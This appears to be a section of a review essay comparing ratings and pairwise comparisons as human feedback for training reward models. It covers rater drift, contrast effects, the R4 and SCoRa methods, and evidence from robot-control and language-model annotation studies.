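Christiano and colleagues write that they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in the robot tasks, but they report no measurements of this. Their experiment on the two forms of feedback used simulated answers, with one reward model learning from choices and another from the exact total reward in each clip. Choices worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact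 totals were hard to predict. In Atari, neither form was consistently better. The simulated scores contained no drift or contrast effects, so the experiment cannot show whether comparisons protect against either.

As in Pref-GUIDE, comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. This gave the agents no reason to end an episode early or prolong it, because the researchers had already removed variable-length episodes, whose endings reveal information about the task.

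People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Raters therefore have to judge an agent for a long time as it improves, and their standards are most likely to change under those conditions.

### The case for ratings

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues for going back to scores. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information and does not show how much better one clip is. The rater also cannot report that both clips are bad, so the algorithm gets no information about how far the agent is from the goal.

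Twenty people who had no experience of the simulated robots tried both methods. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes choosing between two clips, in random order with a break in between. Seven people trained a robot called Cheetah to run, seven trained one called Swimmer to swim, and six trained a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip.

People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but made only 8.7 choices. Each choice involved two clips, so they got through more clips a minute when comparing (about 17). They found comparing more demanding and frustrating than rating, although they liked the two methods equally.

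Agents trained on ratings did better than agents trained on choices in Swimmer, and about equally well in Cheetah. One of the seven Cheetah agents trained on ratings ended with a reward below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. The results of the three most successful people in each task favour ratings, but this is weaker evidence because White and colleagues picked those people by their results.

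The agents learned while people rated them, so a rater's idea of "good" could have changed along the way. White and colleagues acknowledge that people may not rate consistently over time, but they did not measure this. Their method allows for differences between raters by placing the boundary between "bad" and "good" so that the reward model puts the same share of clips in each class as the person did. This adjusts for a rater who is harsh throughout the session, but because all the ratings share one boundary, it can't adjust for a rater becoming harsher.

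### Using ratings only as an order

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor present a different method, R4, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the study in which eight people rated recordings of simulated robots. R4 uses only the order of the ratings, not the distance between them. At each step it picks one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and its class.

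Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

R4's loss falls to zero when the ranks match the ratings. The reward model can predict any returns that produce the right order, so R4 needs no boundaries between classes.

This freedom also lets the rating classes change during training. Early on, when the agent plays badly, R4 can use several classes to distinguish bad clips from worse ones. Once better clips appear, it merges those classes into a single "low quality" class and adds new ones at the top. The researchers connect this with the way people adjust their internal standards, but they tested the changing classes only with simulated ratings computed from the true reward. The classes became finer or coarser, while the reward used to rate any given clip stayed the same. A person whose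 standard rises, however, may put the same clip in a lower class.

The eight human raters scored a fixed set of clips taken from an agent's earlier training, so their ratings did not affect what they saw next. They chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 classes, and could add a lower rating if they saw a clip worse than any before. Seven people rated an arm that reaches for a target, and six rated Hopper, this time trying to hop forward. With the same ratings, R4 did better than White and colleagues' method, with a higher average final return for both the arm (−27.7 against −44.6) and Hopper (1,410 against 724).

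These results show that R4 works well when people use different scales, but not that it works well when ratings are affected by contrast. Using only the order of the ratings removes errors in the size of the gaps between them, but contrast can also put the ratings in the wrong order.

Take two clips, A with a quality of 0.5 and B with a quality of 0.6, and a rater with k = 0.5 in the illustrative formula. The rater's reference level is 0.2 early in training and 0.8 later on:

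| When the person rates the clip | Clip A (quality 0.5) | Clip B (quality 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Early, reference level 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Late, reference level 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

B scores higher than A if the person rates both clips early or both late. But if the person rates A early and B late, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.50. On a scale where scores above 0.6 are "good" and scores from 0.4 to 0.6 are "fair", the worse clip is rated "good" and the better one "fair". R4 would then train the reward model to rank A above B.

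More ratings may not correct this. The researchers show that when ratings contain errors, R4 fits the average rating of each clip, so it learns the right order as long as the errors do not reverse the averages. An improving agent can reverse them, because it produces most of its weaker behaviour early. If the person sees behaviour like A early 80 per cent of the time and behaviour like B late 80 per cent of the time, the averages are

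A: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

B: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.56

If the person saw A and B equally often at both times, A would average 0.50 and B 0.65, which is the right order. Mixing clips from different stages of training would therefore protect R4, and so would short windows like those in Pref-GUIDE.

### What a direct comparison cancels

When a person sees A and B together, the reference level cancels out, as it does within Pref-GUIDE's short windows, so B wins by 0.15 whether the person compares the clips early or late.

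The two clips can still affect each other. Suppose the rater has no earlier standard, judges A at its true quality of 0.5, and then judges B, whose true quality is 0.6, against A. B gets 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.65. Contrast widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.15, but B is still ahead. If B comes first, it gets 0.6 and A gets 0.45, so the gap is again 0.15. Even assimilation usually preserves the order. At k = −0.5, B gets 0.55 when it follows A, which is closer to A's score but still higher.

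This reasoning assumes that contrast affects only the overall judgement. Seeing two things together may also change which features people notice, as it seemed to do among the physicians, and this could change which one they prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) asked one group of people to rate chatbot answers and another to rank them, and the ratings and rankings sometimes disagreed. People who ranked the answers tended to explain how they differed, for example by calling the rejected one "a bit unnatural". People who rated them mostly explained why each answer was good. Because the groups contained different people, some of the disagreement may reflect personal taste.

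A comparison also doesn't cancel influences that affect one side more than the other. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 100, either as text or as computer-generated speech. People saw or heard the answers one after the other, and the second scored about 2.6 points higher on average. This is a position effect, which contrast may not have caused.

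The way a computer displays an answer can have a much larger effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer, which the visitor watched appear, or to show a stored one almost instantly. The paper reports that the same text won 57 per cent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

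Random placement can even out position effects, but it would not help if one agent always responded faster than the other. Designers would have to show both at the same speed, which is easy with recorded clips.

### When both clips are bad

White and colleagues' objection still applies. If an agent has learned nothing, a person can choose the better of two bad clips, and the reward model will learn from that choice the same way it would from a choice between two excellent clips.

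Designers can offer raters more answers than a choice between two clips. In a test of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) let people choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad" as well as either recording. But raters need an absolute standard to decide between those two answers, so contrast can affect their decision. A rater might call two middling clips "Both Good" after watching a beginner and "Both Bad" after watching an expert. The standard Bradley-Terry formula could not use the distinction between these answers.

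Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, describe a model called SCoRa that can use both kinds of feedback. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose worth, R₀, it learns from the data. In a simple version with only two ratings,

probability of rating an item "good" = 1 / (1 + e^(R₀ − R))

where R is the item's worth. An item with R = 1 has a 73 per cent chance of a "good" rating if R₀ = 0, and a 27 per cent chance if R₀ = 2. Comparisons between real items do not involve R₀.

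Fageot and colleagues found that mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when total effort was limited and the order of the best items mattered most. Raters can find the promising items with quick ratings, then put them in order with comparisons. The study used only simulated data, and its model assumes one R₀ for all the ratings, which would not hold for a rater whose standard rises.

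A designer could extend the model by giving each stage of training its own R₀. Comparisons between clips from different stages would establish how good the clips were. Researchers could then use the ratings to estimate the illustrative formula's unknown reference level and how far it had moved. Raters would have to compare old clips with new ones, which people training an agent live do not normally do.

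### Judging whether an agent has improved

The most practical comparison for a trainer is between an agent before and after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people make this comparison. The agent moved around a small grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and time. Participants knew how many points each was worth.

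In each of five rounds, people watched the agent play on one board and corrected its moves. The computer then replaced it with whichever of several previously trained agents best matched the corrections. The researchers warned people that the replacement could be worse. Three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues call the last display "salient-contrast", but the name refers to the choice of board, not to contrast effects. A control group saw no demonstration and had to accept every update. The analysis included 280 people.

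When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0 per cent of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. They may have judged what they saw correctly, because an update could improve play on that board and harm it elsewhere. When an update improved play on the corrected board, people who saw that board recognised the improvement 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for people who saw the board with the largest difference.

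The reported test statistics are too large to come from one result per person, so Solomon and colleagues must have treated each person's several choices as independent. This makes their p-values too small, though a difference of 30 percentage points is hard to dismiss. People who saw the corrected board also felt the demonstration was more helpful for seeing what their feedback had changed. Their satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to how well they could judge the agent overall.

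Showing two clips side by side lets a trainer judge both by the same standard, but the clips may not be typical of the agents. In this experiment, the computer used the true scores to find the most informative board, but a designer who needs human feedback does not have those scores. The designer could instead look for situations where the two agents behave differently and ask people to judge several of them.

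### Ratings and choices in language-model training

Developers of language models who collect comparisons often ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales for this. Some datasets that look like comparisons began as scores. In HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,000 pairs of answers, annotators read both answers and gave each a score from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) turns these scores into preferences by subtracting one from the other, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. Because annotators scored both answers together, a shift in their general standard should mostly cancel out.

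Contrast within the pair matters here because it exaggerates the difference. With k = 0.5, a real difference of 1 point becomes 1.5, and rounding could turn a slight preference into a significant one. A reward model that gives more weight to stronger preferences would then overestimate how much better the better answer is, though one that learns only which answer won would be unaffected.

The strength of a preference may still carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared 75 pairs of answers again in a second session and preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9 per cent) in which they had first called an answer "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6 per cent) in which they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference. The researchers used only the "much better"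 pairs to test their models. If contrast had led people to call some slightly better answers "much better", those pairs would still have been included.

The medium can change how large a difference people need before they choose. When participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study chose one answer over the other, the scores they had given the two differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for speech. Text and speech raters agreed on the better answer for only 53 of 100 questions, even though the words were identical. Preferences formed by reading may therefore be a poor substitute for those formed by listening.

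Whether scoring or choosing takes less effort depends on the task. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged 30 kinds of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The same pool of lawyers gave about 1,500 scores and 1,500 choices. Individual choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for scores, and took less than half as long.

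White and colleagues found that ratings were faster, but their participants only called a two-second clip good or bad. The lawyers who gave scores had to check long documents against detailed lists of criteria. The study with lawyers therefore compares a quick overall choice with a detailed marking scheme, and does not show how a quick overall score would have performed. Length may also have helped the choices, since people often prefer longer answers and a better document may contain more.

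In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also found that people agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. Individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Comparisons remove these differences in generosity and use of the scale. But annotators may differ in these ways without any contrast effect, so the closer agreement is not evidence that comparisons eliminate contrast effects.

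### Inconsistent answers and contrast

Annotators can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had scored the same or similar material more than once. In one dataset, people's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for about 20 per cent of closely matching pairs. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

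Wording also affected the scores. In the other dataset, one person gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores. Leaving them out raised the average by about 13 points and changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The researchers do not know whether excluding these annotators would produce a better reward model.

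None of this is direct evidence of contrast. The person who scored the greeting 10 may have just read an excellent answer, or may have had no real opinion about it and moved the slider almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues favour the second explanation.

A change in the annotator's state could also affect the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions could systematically affect preference labels, and proposes an audit to test this. Comparing two answers would cancel the effect if the annotator became harsher towards both, but not if, for example, a tired annotator began to prefer shorter answers, because that would change which answer wins.

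*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) contains the closest thing to a direct report of contrast in text annotation. One annotator noticed that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have given after more objective texts. The shift is in the same direction as in the Atari trials, but it is one annotator's impression, and the researchers did not measure it. The researchers showed each annotator the texts in a separate random order. If they recorded those orders, they could check whether the same text scored lower when it followed more subjective ones.
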